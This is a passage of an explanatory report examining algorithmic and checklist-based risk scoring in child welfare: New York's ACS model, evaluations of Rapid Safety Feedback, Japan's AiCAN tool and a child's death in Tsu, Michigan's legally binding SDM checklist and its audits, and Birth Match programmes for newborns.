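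The digital rights group EFF condemned the tool in 2025 as "AI theater" and complained that nobody knew what testing, if any, ACS had done. The audit shows that ACS did test it, but the public learned this only because reporters requested the audit. The city requires its agencies to disclose their automated tools each year, and ACS has listed this one. By August 2026, Defector counted six algorithms in use at the agency and reported that the disclosures still lacked details about the training data and how caseworkers use the output. ACS maintains that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review.

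More fundamentally, ACS has not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether it makes removal more likely. Kaufman said that an experiment was not feasible, but Northampton County ran one, so this is hard to accept as a general claim. Because ACS cannot review every case, it could randomly choose which families just above and just below its cut-off to review, then compare what happened to the children in reviewed and unreviewed families. Some staff might object to leaving a family above the cut-off without a review, but the families on either side of it have nearly the same scores.

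### What happened when whole states adopted such tools

Two larger studies offer some evidence on whether second reviews protect children. Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process*, evaluated a statewide rollout of Rapid Safety Feedback over several years. They compared children who received the extra review after the model rated them as high risk with children who received the usual service. The outcome was severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect within 12 months of the earlier investigation.

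The programme did not reduce later maltreatment. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means less maltreatment. The children were not randomly assigned, so hidden differences between the groups could have masked a small benefit. Parker and colleagues also suggest that maltreatment up to a year later may be too distant an outcome for judging a process meant to improve one investigation and its safety plan. That is a fair point about the study, but the tool's promoters had presented it as a way to prevent deaths.

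*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers just over a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states, including Illinois and New York. Of these counties, 116 used Rapid Safety Feedback. Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after their county adopted a tool with similar children from the year before.

| Outcome | Group | Change after adoption |
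|---|---|---|
| Agency confirms maltreatment | All children | −0.8 points |
| | Black children | −0.8 points |
| | Hispanic children | −1.2 points |
| | White children | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| | Tenth of children at highest risk | +2.1 points |
| Agency confirms maltreatment again within 12 months | All children | +1.3 points |

The overall rate of confirmed maltreatment fell about 4 percent from its earlier level. The rate rose among the children at highest risk, as one would expect if reviewers pushed caseworkers to look harder at those families, who were also more likely to receive public assistance. But Eiermann had no access to the tools' actual scores and estimated each child's risk with a separate model, so these may not be the children the agencies flagged.

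The rise in repeat findings in the last row probably has little to do with the tools. As a check, Eiermann repeated the analysis with a false adoption date one year before the real one, when the counties had no tool, and found the same 1.3-point rise. Something else was already pushing repeat findings up. They did not fall in any version of the analysis.

The racial results are also less certain than the paper suggests. The estimates for Black and white children are 0.3 points apart, well within the margin of error. When Eiermann used only the third to tenth months after adoption, to allow for a slow start, the change for Black children was zero. For Hispanic children, the test with the false date produced a significant rise of 1.3 points, so even in a year without any tool, their rate could move by as much as the supposed effect. The study also has no comparison group of counties that never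 adopted a tool, so it relies on statistical adjustments to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time.

Even a real fall in confirmed maltreatment could mean either that caseworkers cleared more innocent parents or that they missed more abuse, and the data are not enough to tell which. Eiermann reports that since late 2018 more jurisdictions have dropped tools of this type than have adopted them, usually because they doubted the tools' long-term effect and not because of cost.

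### When nobody on the case knows about the score

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers when the model flags a case, according to The Markup. But Eiermann writes that what appears to be the same model flags high-risk children to caseworkers and supervisors at case meetings. Practice may have changed, and a caseworker who is called to an action meeting may guess the reason anyway. Parents have fewer clues that their case was flagged. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, has found no trace of the tool in the evidence that ACS hands over.

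There is good reason to keep the score from caseworkers, because someone who knows that a computer has ranked a family among the most dangerous in the city may see danger in an untidy kitchen. The alerts in Illinois show how badly a score can mislead. Allegheny County also keeps its hotline score from investigators.

In New York, however, hiding the score does not keep it from influencing the investigation. Allegheny's screeners use their score before an investigation begins, whereas New York's score brings in a senior colleague who gives the caseworker instructions during one. The caseworker may think an experienced person saw something worrying in the file, when in fact a model selected the case. The caseworker also loses the chance to correct the model. Allegheny's screeners could disregard a score that was based on a father who was in jail. But a New York caseworker who knows that a string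 of calls came from a vengeful ex-partner has no reason to mention it if nobody has explained that the calls helped trigger the review.

ACS says that staff decide on interventions and that a machine never does so directly. That is accurate for removals, but a score above the cut-off automatically triggers a review, and people decide what to do afterwards. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) describes such models more precisely, as among the "management tools" that supervisors need to direct resources. The model supports managers, who have to ration reviews, but whether it also supports caseworkers depends on the quality of the reviewer's advice.

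The extra scrutiny can matter to a parent even if humans make every later decision, because people who look harder find more. Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother who grew up in foster care and lost her first child to it, told The Markup about weekly ACS visits to her baby daughter. Her history would explain close supervision without any score, and she will probably never learn whether one played a part. Parents also never learned that their cases had been selected when ACS chose them by the child's age or a caretaker's drug use. The model makes this secrecy harder to defend, because a parent could guess that a newborn would attract attention but could hardly guess the model's 279 variables.

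An agency could keep the score hidden but still tell the caseworker which facts in the record led to the review, and ask whether those facts are correct. It could also choose some cases for review at random. Reviewers would then not know whether a family had been selected because of a high score, and they would sometimes review the case of a child whose score was mistakenly low.

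## Japan: a child's death and a national tool that was shelved

In July 2023 a percentage from an AI assessment made news in Japan after a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, Mie Prefecture. The figure was as easy to misread as the Illinois scores, which alarmed caseworkers because they looked like probabilities of death. The Japan Times reported that the prefecture had decided not to take the girl into temporary custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". An outside review later found that staff had hardly used the assessment.

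Temporary custody is Japan's form of emergency removal. Child consultation centres, the local agencies that respond to reports of abuse, can use it to keep a child away from home, in principle for up to two months.

*A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) traces Mie's system back to the deaths of two infants in 2012. Staff began using a standard risk assessment tool in 2014, and a national research institute, AIST, later analysed about 6,000 of the prefecture's cases. After a year's trial, all of Mie's centres adopted the system in July 2020, through a tablet app called AiCAN. One of the researchers founded the company that supplies the app, which has the same name. Press reports in 2023 put the number of past cases at about 13,000, perhaps because the prefecture had kept adding cases.

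### The decision and the figure

Mie Prefecture's Child Abuse Death Review Committee (2024) reconstructed the girl's life from agency records and interviews. Her mother gave birth alone at home in February 2019 and left the baby at a hospital "baby hatch" eight days later. The girl lived in infant homes until March 2021, when she went back to her mother and two sisters.

On 8 February 2022 the girl's nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and both ears. She had told nursery staff that her mother squeezed and banged her. Under national guidance, a centre should go and observe the child, but the centre's staff first visited the mother to ask about the bruises. They spoke to her at the front door and did not inspect the bed or toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. They thought the bruises too slight to attribute to abuse, and the mother seemed willing to take advice, so they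 left the girl at home and planned to check on her regularly.

The next day, the system produced a figure of 39 percent, meaning that staff had taken children into custody in 39 percent of similar past cases. The committee found no log-in record to suggest that the caseworker or their managers had looked at a result on the day they decided. Results usually took until the following day, and staff used the tablets mainly to share photographs and notes. AiCAN replied that its system displays results immediately, so it is unclear whether the delay came from the centre's procedures or an earlier version of the software.

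Mie's governor, Katsuyuki Ichimi, told reporters in July 2023 that "the AI figures are only for reference," according to a Fox News article that wrongly attributes the custody decision to the police. The committee's findings support the governor's account of this decision. Kishimoto and Kudo go further and argue that the press made the AI a scapegoat, which drew attention away from the people who had made the decision.

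But even a late figure can reassure people. The head of the centre said that 39 percent had seemed about right to specialists, given what they knew in February 2022. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, were similarly uncritical of scores that matched their own view.

The centre also had a simpler guide that supported more caution. In *Introduction of an AI-Based Child Abuse Support System in Mie Prefecture*, the Mie Child Consultation Centre lists circumstances in which staff should consider custody. They include bruises above the neck, which the girl had, and losing contact with the parent or child while the centre is working with the family, which happened next.

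### The fifteen months that followed

From July 2022 the girl did not attend nursery at all. The nursery asked the centre for a home visit in August and pressed for one again in December. She had missed a routine health check, and her weight had barely risen during her first year at the nursery, a possible sign of neglect that the agencies never discussed. The centre confirmed that her eldest sister was attending school and wrongly took this to mean that the girl was safe too.

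On 17 May 2023 the centre realised that it had been unable to see her for about ten months. An ambulance took her to hospital on 25 May, and she died the next morning. The police arrested her mother in June on suspicion of injury resulting in death. In March 2024 a criminal court found that the abuse had been continuing, which the committee had been unable to confirm from its own evidence.

Staff had not met the family again, so nobody updated the 39 percent figure. When the girl died, the figure was more than a year old and did not reflect her long absence. Even a perfect model could not have accounted for the absence unless someone had entered the new facts.

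### Why a custody rate does not measure danger

AIST's announcement, *Development of an AI-Based Child Abuse Response Support System* (2019), described the system as predicting, among other things, how dangerous the abuse was. The health ministry's *Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases* (2022) defines the custody rate as a guide to how often staff took children into custody in past cases with a similar pattern of answers on the risk sheet. Like the removal scores in Allegheny, the rate describes what officials did, not how dangerous the abuse was. A centre's decisions also depend on other things, such as whether it has a free bed. Mie's two temporary shelters had room for 35 children in total.

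Suppose the system finds 100 past cases with nearly the same answers as a new one. These invented numbers show how the custody rate and the danger can come apart:

| 100 similar past cases | Children taken into custody | Children who would have come to serious harm at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious staff, beds available | 39 | 20 |
| Same families, shelter usually full | 15 | 20 |
| Same answers, but a danger the sheet does not cover | 39 | 40 |

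The system shows only the middle column. That figure falls from 39 percent in the first row to 15 percent in the second, although the children are in the same danger. It is 39 percent again in the third row, but the danger there is twice that in the first.

The answers may also be wrong. In the Tsu case, staff had ticked "no" for items they had not checked. If the system used those answers, it compared the girl with children whose families had been checked and cleared of those concerns, which could have lowered the figure.

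Even so, 39 percent was high for a custody rate. In fiscal 2022 Japan's centres handled 214,843 abuse consultations and placed children in temporary custody because of abuse 29,860 times, or about 14 times per 100 consultations. By that comparison, staff had taken children in cases like the girl's into custody nearly three times as often as usual. A worker who compares 39 percent with this usual rate will see a reason to look at the case again, whereas comparing it with 50 percent will suggest leaving the child at home.

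Tests of accuracy can hide the same problem. The health ministry published a trial calculation in which a model sorted 1,731 past cases from Mie into those that needed custody and those that did not. Its results matched the staff's decisions in 91 percent of cases. But staff had taken only 249 of the children into custody, so a model that never recommended custody would have matched 86 percent of the time. The trial model missed 84 of those 249 children and recommended custody for 77 others whom staff had left at home. The test counts all 77 as mistakes, even if some of those children later came to harm.

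### The national tool

While Mie was using its own system, the national government was developing one for the whole country. Ministers had called for such a tool in 2019, and the health ministry started the project in fiscal 2021. The Children and Families Agency later took it over. The project had cost about 1 billion yen, or nearly $7 million, by the time the agency shelved the tool.

The model was trained on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. A worker would answer 91 items about matters such as injuries and the parents' attitude, and the tool would give scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of repeated abuse. The ministry expected it to help inexperienced staff in particular. By April 2023, almost half the country's child welfare officers had less than three years' experience.

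In autumn 2024 the Nomura Research Institute tested the prototype on 100 past cases from ten local authorities. Staff entered what they had known at the time, and senior staff at each centre judged whether the scores fitted their own view of the case. Nomura Research Institute's *Survey on the Use of Digital Technology in Child Consultation Centres* (2025) gives the results:

| Senior staff's view of the score | Custody score | Repeat-abuse score |
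|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Unable to judge | 1 | 5 |

The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported errors in about 60 percent of cases, meaning that senior staff thought the custody score was too low, too high or too vague. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children, so a model that judged danger better than the staff would also have done badly. The centres had also chosen the cases to cover different types of abuse and custody decisions, so the figure may not hold for ordinary reports.

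Still, the staff's objections were specific enough to take seriously. The sheet had one item for bruises and wounds, so a graze counted the same as several old and new bruises. It had no item for a child who was frightened of a parent, or for serious weight loss that had not crossed a clinical threshold. It also left out protective factors, such as grandparents who could take the child in. When staff could tick only a few items, the tool gave a range too wide to help, often in cases where they were unsure themselves.

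More training data would not solve this, because the new records would lack the same facts. A longer checklist might, but staff already found it burdensome to agree on 91 items one by one. Another weakness in the data was that, according to an earlier survey, only about a tenth of the centres that used risk sheets did anything to keep their staff's ratings consistent.

Nomura's study set three conditions for a national launch. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, the tool had to fit into an urgent meeting, and a high-risk case must never receive a low score. No method of prediction could meet the last condition without flagging a very large number of families, and nobody tested whether experienced staff could meet it. But senior staff thought the tool's scores were too low in 41 cases out of 100, so it would have failed even a much more lenient standard. Some staff feared that it would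 give a false first impression to newer colleagues, whom it was supposed to help most.

The agency announced in December 2024 that it would postpone the release, but the decision became widely known only when Yomiuri reported it in March 2025. The government still set aside money for a national AI tool to transcribe and summarise interviews, because staff spend more time on records and research than on any other task. The agency also plans to develop another risk tool later, which would be trained on written case notes instead of ticked boxes.

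Kishimoto and Kudo write that Japanese officials find it hard to end a project once it has begun, because doing so looks like an admission of failure and can damage careers. They recommend that agencies set the conditions for continuing or stopping in advance. The Children and Families Agency deserves credit for testing its tool before launch and accepting a bad result, but the conditions in Nomura's study came after the prototype was nearly complete and most of the money had been spent.

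### Who is responsible when staff follow a score

In Tsu, staff decided before they had the figure. If it had arrived a day earlier, they might have cited it as a reason to leave the girl at home, and it would have been harder to determine who was to blame. The committee aimed to prevent another death, not to judge individuals, but its findings suggest what each party should be held responsible for.

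A caseworker is responsible for the facts that only a person can gather, by seeing the child, checking the parent's explanation and not recording "no" when the answer is unknown. A low figure does not excuse failing to do this. But it would be unfair to blame a new worker for reading 39 percent as a low risk if nobody had explained what it meant. The girl's caseworker changed in spring 2022, and the committee found that, more generally, the centre did too little to train and support staff who transferred in.

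The manager who approves the decision should ask what it is based on. In the Tsu case, the recorded reasons were inadequate, and the committee recommended that whenever a centre leaves a child at home after a report of abuse, it should record objective reasons and plan when to reassess the risk. Such a record would also show whether the centre had really used a figure "only for reference".

Most of the responsibility lies with the agency, which chooses the tool, trains the staff and decides how often someone must see each child. In *Carrying Out Measures to Prevent a Recurrence*, Mie Prefecture said that staff would reassess the risk whenever a family's circumstances changed. At least once a month, someone would also see each child who was not attending nursery or school. Previously, a phone call every three months had sometimes been enough. These changes address what went wrong in 2022 and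 2023 more directly than a better model would. The committee thought staff had used the AI's assessment too little, and the prefecture later told them to be sure to check it too. That gives the AI's figure more influence than it had in 2022, so the prefecture now has a stronger duty to explain what the figure measures.

Developers should be accountable for how they describe and test their product, even though they do not make the custody decision. If a screen shows a custody rate, it should also show the average rate, the date of the last update, and a warning that the number is not the chance of harm. The public knows less about this part of the Mie case. None of the committee's five members was an AI specialist, and its report discusses the system in only two short passages.

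Since June 2025, a centre must ask a judge for a warrant before it takes a child into temporary custody or within seven days afterwards, with exceptions such as parental consent, according to PwC Consulting's *Survey of How Child Consultation Centres Are Organised* (2026). The rule gives families a check on custody based on a mistakenly high score, but it does not cover decisions to leave a child at home because of a low score, since these do not require a warrant.

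## Michigan's law: a checklist score that sets the legal category of a case

Staff in Tsu could decide about a child without looking at the AI's figure, but in Michigan, once caseworkers confirm abuse or neglect, state law classifies the case by its score on a checklist. Families with a low or moderate score are directed to community services, while a higher score requires the agency to open a protective services case.

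### The five legal categories

Since July 1999, section 722.628d of the Michigan Legislature's *Child Protection Law* (1975) has set how the state's Department of Health and Human Services must respond to each investigation. The Legislature last amended the section in 2022, and that version remains in force.

| Category | What the investigation finds | Result of the checklist | What the department must do |
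|---|---|---|---|
| V | No evidence of abuse or neglect | Plays no part | Nothing further |
| IV | No preponderance of evidence | Some future risk of harm | Help the family take up voluntary services |
| III | A preponderance of evidence | Low or moderate risk | Help the family get community services |
| II | Evidence of abuse or neglect | High or intensive risk | Open a protective services case |
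| I | Evidence, plus a ground for going to court | Plays no direct part | Open a case and petition a court |

A preponderance of evidence means that abuse or neglect more likely than not took place. The law's wording for Category II mentions only "evidence", but the department's manual requires a preponderance there too. So when there are no grounds for going to court, the score alone separates a Category II family from a Category III family.

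The difference grows if the family refuses services. In Category III, the department must consider moving the case up to Category II. In Category II, a refusal moves the case to Category I, and the department must petition a court. A judge still has to weigh the evidence, but a family with a moderate score could have refused the same services without automatically facing a petition.

The Michigan Legislature defines the tool as a particular department form from 1995, or any revision that "better measures the risk of future harm". The statute gives the result legal force but leaves the questions, points and cut-offs to the department. The department could change which families get a mandatory case by moving a cut-off one point, without a vote in the legislature.

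### Twenty-two answers and two totals

The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Assessments* (2023), a chapter of the caseworkers' manual, sets out the form. At the end of the investigation, a caseworker answers eleven items about neglect and eleven about abuse. Each set produces a score, and the higher score sets the risk level at low, moderate, high or intensive.

Some items are simple counts, such as whether four or more children live in the home. Others require an opinion, such as whether the parent can control impulses or whether a second caretaker has low self-esteem. Earlier complaints count even if the agency found nothing. The form treats a mother who takes prescribed antidepressants as having a current "mental health problem", whether or not the treatment is working. Another item is whether the main caretaker views the incident less seriously than the department does,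 so a parent who disputes the allegation may get a higher risk score than one who accepts it.

The manual doesn't give the points or cut-offs. A similar form from Iowa's health and human services department shows how such scoring works. Earlier abuse assessments can add as many as three points, and a second caregiver with no drug or alcohol problem takes one point off. A neglect score below 0 means low risk, 0 to 4 means moderate, and 5 or more means high.

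Michigan's manual allows two kinds of override, both of which can only raise the risk level. Certain facts, such as a child's death from abuse or a deliberate injury to an infant, automatically set the level to intensive. A caseworker who thinks the form has missed something can also raise the level by one step with a supervisor's approval. Staff can therefore override a moderate score by raising it, but they have to accept a high score.

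### How one answer can change the category

Suppose the department investigates the teacher's report about the hungry six-year-old and confirms that the mother neglected the child. Suppose also that the abuse scale gives a low result. The items in the example below come from Michigan's neglect scale, but the value of one point for each risk factor is invented, and the cut-off of 5 for high risk comes from Iowa's form.

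| Item | What the caseworker finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Current complaint includes neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Two or more earlier neglect complaints | Yes, though the agency confirmed neither | 1 |
| Inadequate physical care | Yes | 1 |
| Mental health problem in the past year | Yes, the mother takes antidepressants | 1 |
| Six other items | No risk factor | 0 |
| Social support | A sister two hours away sometimes helps | 0 or 1 |
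| **Total** | | **4 or 5** |

If the caseworker counts the sister as support, the total is 4, the risk is moderate and the case belongs in Category III. If the caseworker thinks the sister's help is too limited to count, the total is 5 and the department must open a Category II case. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Updated Services Plan and Case Closure* (2022) requires that case to stay open until a reassessment lowers the risk level or a supervisor approves closing it.

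Both answers about the sister are reasonable. But a caseworker who gives the second answer and thinks a mandatory case would be a mistake cannot record that opinion as an override. The caseworker can lower the result only by changing an answer.

### What the caseworker still decides

The caseworker gathers the facts, judges whether they prove abuse or neglect, and answers the checklist items, subject to a supervisor's approval. If the case is confirmed, the risk score determines which of two responses the law requires. The score does not determine whether the child is removed, because a separate safety assessment covers immediate danger and whether the child can stay at home. It also does not trigger the investigation, although Michigan has a system for matching birth records that can.

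A court petition restricts the risk level a family can have, whatever its score. If the department files one, the manual says the case must be in Category I and the risk level "must be either high or intensive". A family whose 22 answers add up to a moderate score would therefore need a higher risk level to satisfy the manual.

Michigan's form can be totalled on paper, but it has more effect on a case than most machine learning models used at hotlines, mainly because the law ties the case's legal category to the score. The risk score in the Colorado trial drew on years of records, but teams could ignore it, and it barely changed the share of families they investigated. Minnesota adopted Michigan's form, and all of its counties were using the system as "decision support" by the end of 2003, according to NCCD's *2017 Supplemental Item Report* (2017), published by the organisation that developed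 SDM. Much the same questions can therefore be used to inform a worker's decision in Minnesota and to set a case's legal category in Michigan.

A short form may also be easier to write into law than a model like New York's, which has 279 variables. A legislature can refer to a form by its number, and a parent's lawyer can redo the sum. But while caseworkers cannot change the records that feed a predictive model, they fill in Michigan's form themselves, and because it is simple they can often guess which answer would change the result. They therefore still have plenty of discretion in how they answer, even though the law takes away their discretion over the outcome.

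### What the auditors found

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General has twice compared completed forms with the evidence in the case files, in *Children's Protective Services Investigations* (2018) and a follow-up report of the same title (2024). In both, a "wrong" level is one that does not match the file. The auditors did not test whether the levels predicted harm.

| | 2018 audit | 2024 follow-up |
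|---|---|---|
| Completed forms checked | 156 | 97 |
| Wrong risk level | 57 (37%) | 28 (29%) |
| Level too low | 46 | 25 |
| Level too high | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong legal category as a result | 8 | 8 |

Eight of the 156 cases were in the wrong category. All eight were in Category III, which had only 36 cases in the audit's full sample, so more than a fifth of them should have been in Category II. For most families in the sample, the choice between Categories II and III did not arise because the department had not confirmed any maltreatment.

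Software caused some of the errors found in the first audit. The case management system filled in seven of the 22 answers from its own records, and faulty code often produced wrong answers to six of those seven questions. Caseworkers had to catch the mistakes. When the auditors searched the whole database, they found 6,200 completed investigations with a wrong risk level and another 23,900 that might have one. At least 163 confirmed cases were in Category III when they belonged in Category II.

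The department stopped the automatic answers in July 2017, so they could not have caused the errors in the follow-up. Those errors occurred because caseworkers gave answers that contradicted the evidence they had collected. The share of wrong levels fell, but the share of forms that led to a wrong category rose from 5 to 8 percent. The samples are too small to show whether either change is real.

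In both audits, most of the wrong levels were too low. One possible reason is haste. Investigators have less work to do when they answer "no", because the manual requires a written explanation only for answers that count as risk factors. In the auditors' 2018 survey, 63 percent of investigators said their caseload had made it harder to follow policy. More than a third admitted that, to meet the deadline, they had submitted an investigation they knew broke a policy requirement. In about 40 percent of the cases the auditors reviewed, the department could not show that anyone had fully checked the family's history, which several items on the form depend on.

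The department accepted the follow-up's finding on risk levels. In May 2023 it said it wanted to revise the form's "potentially subjective and ambiguous language" and had asked the legislature for $12 million towards a new computer system that would let it do so. The manual issued that August still contained the 22 items.

The biggest correction so far has been to stop the score from determining who is listed on the state's Central Registry of perpetrators. Until November 2022, a Category II classification also put the parent's name on the registry. The first audit found 205 people missing from it because of the 163 wrong classifications, and the opposite mistake could have listed a parent who did not belong there. Since the law changed, a listing depends on what the department has confirmed, such as sexual abuse or serious physical harm. The fifth point in the example would therefore no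 longer put the mother on the registry.

### Answers that follow the decision

Investigators deliberately lowered some of the scores. Until October 2016, a software fault let them reduce the calculated risk level by one step, against policy, and they did so in 1,046 investigations. In one case, an investigator found that a mother and stepfather had abused and neglected a child, then lowered the risk level from high to moderate. The family got a referral to community services instead of mandatory services.

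The auditors did not establish why investigators lowered these scores, or how many now get the same result by changing an answer. Research from Queensland, Australia, suggests that some would. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) observed that many workers using SDM made the decision first and completed the form afterwards, as a record for the agency. Some chose answers that would produce the result they already favoured, so the form made it look as if the tool had guided the decision.

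*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar habit, found during eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. The agency used an assessment of children's needs to set payments to foster parents, and caseworkers sometimes raised the scores so that good foster parents would get more money and keep the child. This is the closer parallel to Michigan, because the score had a fixed consequence, which gave caseworkers a reason to choose the score that would produce the outcome they wanted.

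In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022), Saxena and other colleagues compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, an older checklist that many states adopted, with the risks that the same caseworkers described in their notes. The two often did not match. Notes can be incomplete, so a mismatch does not prove that the score was wrong. But the Michigan auditors also found checklist answers that conflicted with the case file, and anyone who trains a predictive model on completed checklists will build these errors into it.

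Caseworkers who adjust a form may be acting in good faith. The caseworker who counts the sister as support may have met her and may be right. But the file will show a moderate score and no sign that the caseworker disagreed with the form.

### The case for treating families alike

The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services defends the checklist mainly on grounds of consistency. Its *Disposition and Structured Decision Making* says that SDM produces consistent decisions across workers and offices. The *SDM Combined Assessment Procedure Manual* (2026), published by Evident Change, as SDM's developer is now called, adds that the facts of the case guide decisions that might otherwise rest on individual judgement alone. An early evaluation by Wagner, Hull and Luttrell (1995), *Michigan Department of Social Services Risk-Based Structured Decision-Making System*, provides some evidence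 of benefits in practice. It found that families in counties using the system had more contact with services.

Consistency matters a great deal when the state can intervene in a family against its will. Without a rule, a mother in one county might get a mandatory case for something that would bring only a referral in the next. The form also gives her specific answers to contest. She can show that her sister does help, whereas a supervisor's general impression would be harder to challenge. The audits count partly in the form's favour too, because auditors could find the errors by checking its 22 answers against the file, and nobody knows how many mistakes the same caseworkers would have made without it.

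But the rule makes only the last step consistent. If three in ten forms have the wrong level, two families with the same facts can still be put in different categories. The developer's claim of validity is also limited, because the form predicts further contact with the agency, not harm to the child.

Michigan could keep the form and allow overrides in both directions. Missouri already does something similar while it revises its own SDM tool. Under the Missouri Children's Division's *Risk Assessments Scored "High" or "Very High"* (2026), a worker who gets a high score but does not recommend opening a case must discuss it with a manager before closing the report. Some downward overrides would be mistakes, and the case of the mother and stepfather may have been one. But a supervisor or auditor can examine a recorded disagreement, and is much less likely to question an answer on the form about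 a helpful sister.

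## Birth Match: a data match that opens a case on a newborn

Michigan's checklist applies only after a caseworker has investigated a family and confirmed abuse or neglect. The state's Birth Match system can also start a case when a baby is born. It compares new birth records with a list of parents who lost their rights to an earlier child or seriously harmed one. If it finds a match, the agency automatically opens a case on the newborn, even if nobody has reported a concern about that baby.

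Birth Match applies a fixed rule to old records rather than calculating a score. The rule is still a prediction, because it treats something a parent did in the past as a sign of danger to a different child.

Five states used Birth Match in May 2022: Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri and Texas. Michigan was the first to use it and Missouri the most recent. These details come from *Protecting new babies born to maltreaters*, a comparison of the programmes that Marie Cohen, a supporter of Birth Match, wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

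### Two babies in Detroit

In September 2000 a father in Detroit killed his seven-month-old daughter, Miracle Jackson. The same week, a five-month-old boy named Jamar was severely beaten. Courts had already terminated the parental rights of Miracle's mother and Jamar's parents to older children, but nobody had checked on the new babies.

Michigan law already required the agency to go to court if such a parent had another baby and the agency found a risk of harm. But the agency learned of these births only by chance, as Stacie Bladen, then a senior official in the state's children's services, told the federal commission on child abuse deaths in *Birth Match System* (2014). That September the heads of Michigan's human services and health departments agreed to compare their records.

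The legal reasoning behind Birth Match predates the software. Under the doctrine of anticipatory neglect, a court can use a parent's treatment of one child as evidence of how the parent would treat another, and can take jurisdiction over a child on this basis alone. Bladen cited Michigan decisions from 1973 and 1977, and a 2005 decision that extended the doctrine to abuse. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Protecting Newborns from Harm with Data-Sharing* explains that a 1997 federal act also required states to limit the right to reunification for parents who had lost their rights to an earlier child or committed an act such as killing one.

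These rules concern families whose cases have already reached an agency or a court. Birth Match uses the same inference to find new families.

### The case for checking every match

Babies cannot describe what happens to them, and few outsiders see them. Children under one die from abuse and neglect at three times the rate of older children, according to Data-Smart City Solutions. Richard Barth of the University of Maryland told the federal commission that using birth records in this way was "allowable, reasonable, and achievable". In *Data Elements Needed to Inform Practice and Policy*, Barth (2014) wrote that the main challenge was overcoming reluctance to produce any false positives. The commission recommended Birth Match in 2016, and Grand Challenges for Social Work (2017) urged the federal government to encourage states to adopt it.

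Cohen gives recent examples of babies who went unprotected, including Kemy Washington, who died of starvation and dehydration in the District of Columbia at 20 months old. Police found her beside her mother, who had overdosed. The child protection agency had removed Kemy's older sister because of the mother's drug use. Kemy's grandmother called the agency twice, but no policy allowed it to check on a baby just because the mother had lost custody of another child.

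A visit soon after the birth might have helped Kemy. But a match based on terminated parental rights would have missed her, because her sister was placed with a relative under a guardianship and their mother never lost those rights. Cohen therefore wants the list to include every parent who has lost custody because of abuse or neglect.

Idaho took a different approach after a 12-day-old boy named Benji died there in December 2025. The state had removed five of his older siblings, and several people had asked the authorities to check on him. Under a law signed in April 2026, the agency has 12 hours to verify certain facts about a parent's past, such as a termination of parental rights for abuse or neglect. If they are true, it must see the baby immediately. But the law applies only if a mandatory reporter, someone with a legal duty to report suspected abuse, has raised one of these facts and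 the child is aged one or younger. Cohen considers this too weak because some babies have nobody to report for them. However, the process still starts with a person's concern about a particular baby.

### Michigan: a referral without a caller

According to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Special Investigative Situations* (2025), a chapter of the caseworkers' manual, the list includes parents whose rights a court terminated in a child protection case and parents who caused a child's death through confirmed abuse or neglect. Staff must also ask to add people responsible for other very serious abuse, such as torture, if termination of parental rights will not follow. This can include a parent's partner who has no parental rights. The agency's policy office decides on each request.

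When a name matches, software creates a referral and emails the director of the state hotline. *CPS Intake Special Cases* (2026), another chapter of the department's manual, mainly requires hotline staff to check whether the parent really has the history in question. If not, staff must screen the referral out. If so, they must assign it for investigation unless an investigation of the new birth is already pending or open.

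A match requires an investigation even without information suggesting harm, or a threat of harm, to the newborn. The same manual requires such information for many ordinary calls. An allegation that a parent uses drugs, or an allegation of domestic violence, is not enough on its own for an investigation. The caller also has to describe something that suggests harm, or a threat of harm, to the child.

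Human judgement has a larger role once a caseworker visits. The caseworker must decide whether there is "threatened harm", which Bladen defined as harm that is likely because of a current or past circumstance. A past circumstance counts unless there is evidence that the parent has resolved the problem. According to Cohen, caseworkers should consider how serious the earlier maltreatment was, how long ago it happened, whether services helped, and how the family lives now.

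If the caseworker confirms threatened harm, the checklist then sets the case's legal category. The same history can therefore count three times, since it triggers the investigation, can support the finding, and can add points on the checklist if it includes earlier complaints.

A match does not determine whether a newborn is removed. Bladen told the commission that the agency does not take a newborn simply because of a parent's past. If the caseworker finds the baby unsafe, the agency must ask a court to order removal or supervision at home.

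### Maryland: a visit within five days

Maryland's programme began more cautiously. A bill failed in 2008 amid legislators' concerns about the privacy of birth records and about presuming that a parent would repeat past abuse. The version that passed in 2009 used a milder response than an investigation and a look-back period of five years, which the legislature extended to ten in 2018.

The Maryland Department of Human Services' *Birth Match Response Policy* (2025) has set the procedure since September 2025. The health department looks for new births to people who, in the past ten years, either lost their parental rights because of an official finding of abuse or neglect, or were convicted of the murder, attempted murder or manslaughter of a child.

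State staff have 48 hours to verify the match. They discard duplicates and matches for babies who are already in care or adopted, and send the rest to the local department where the family lives. Local staff then have 24 hours to create a referral. They can screen it out only if the parent "was not convicted" or the baby has been adopted. The first ground presumably applies only to matches based on a crime. Otherwise it would exclude most parents who lost their parental rights, since that does not require a criminal conviction.

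A caseworker must visit within five days and see the baby, the baby's caregiver and the parent whose name matched. The local department must finish its assessment within 30 days, using standard forms that cover safety, risk and the family's needs. A supervisor must approve each form.

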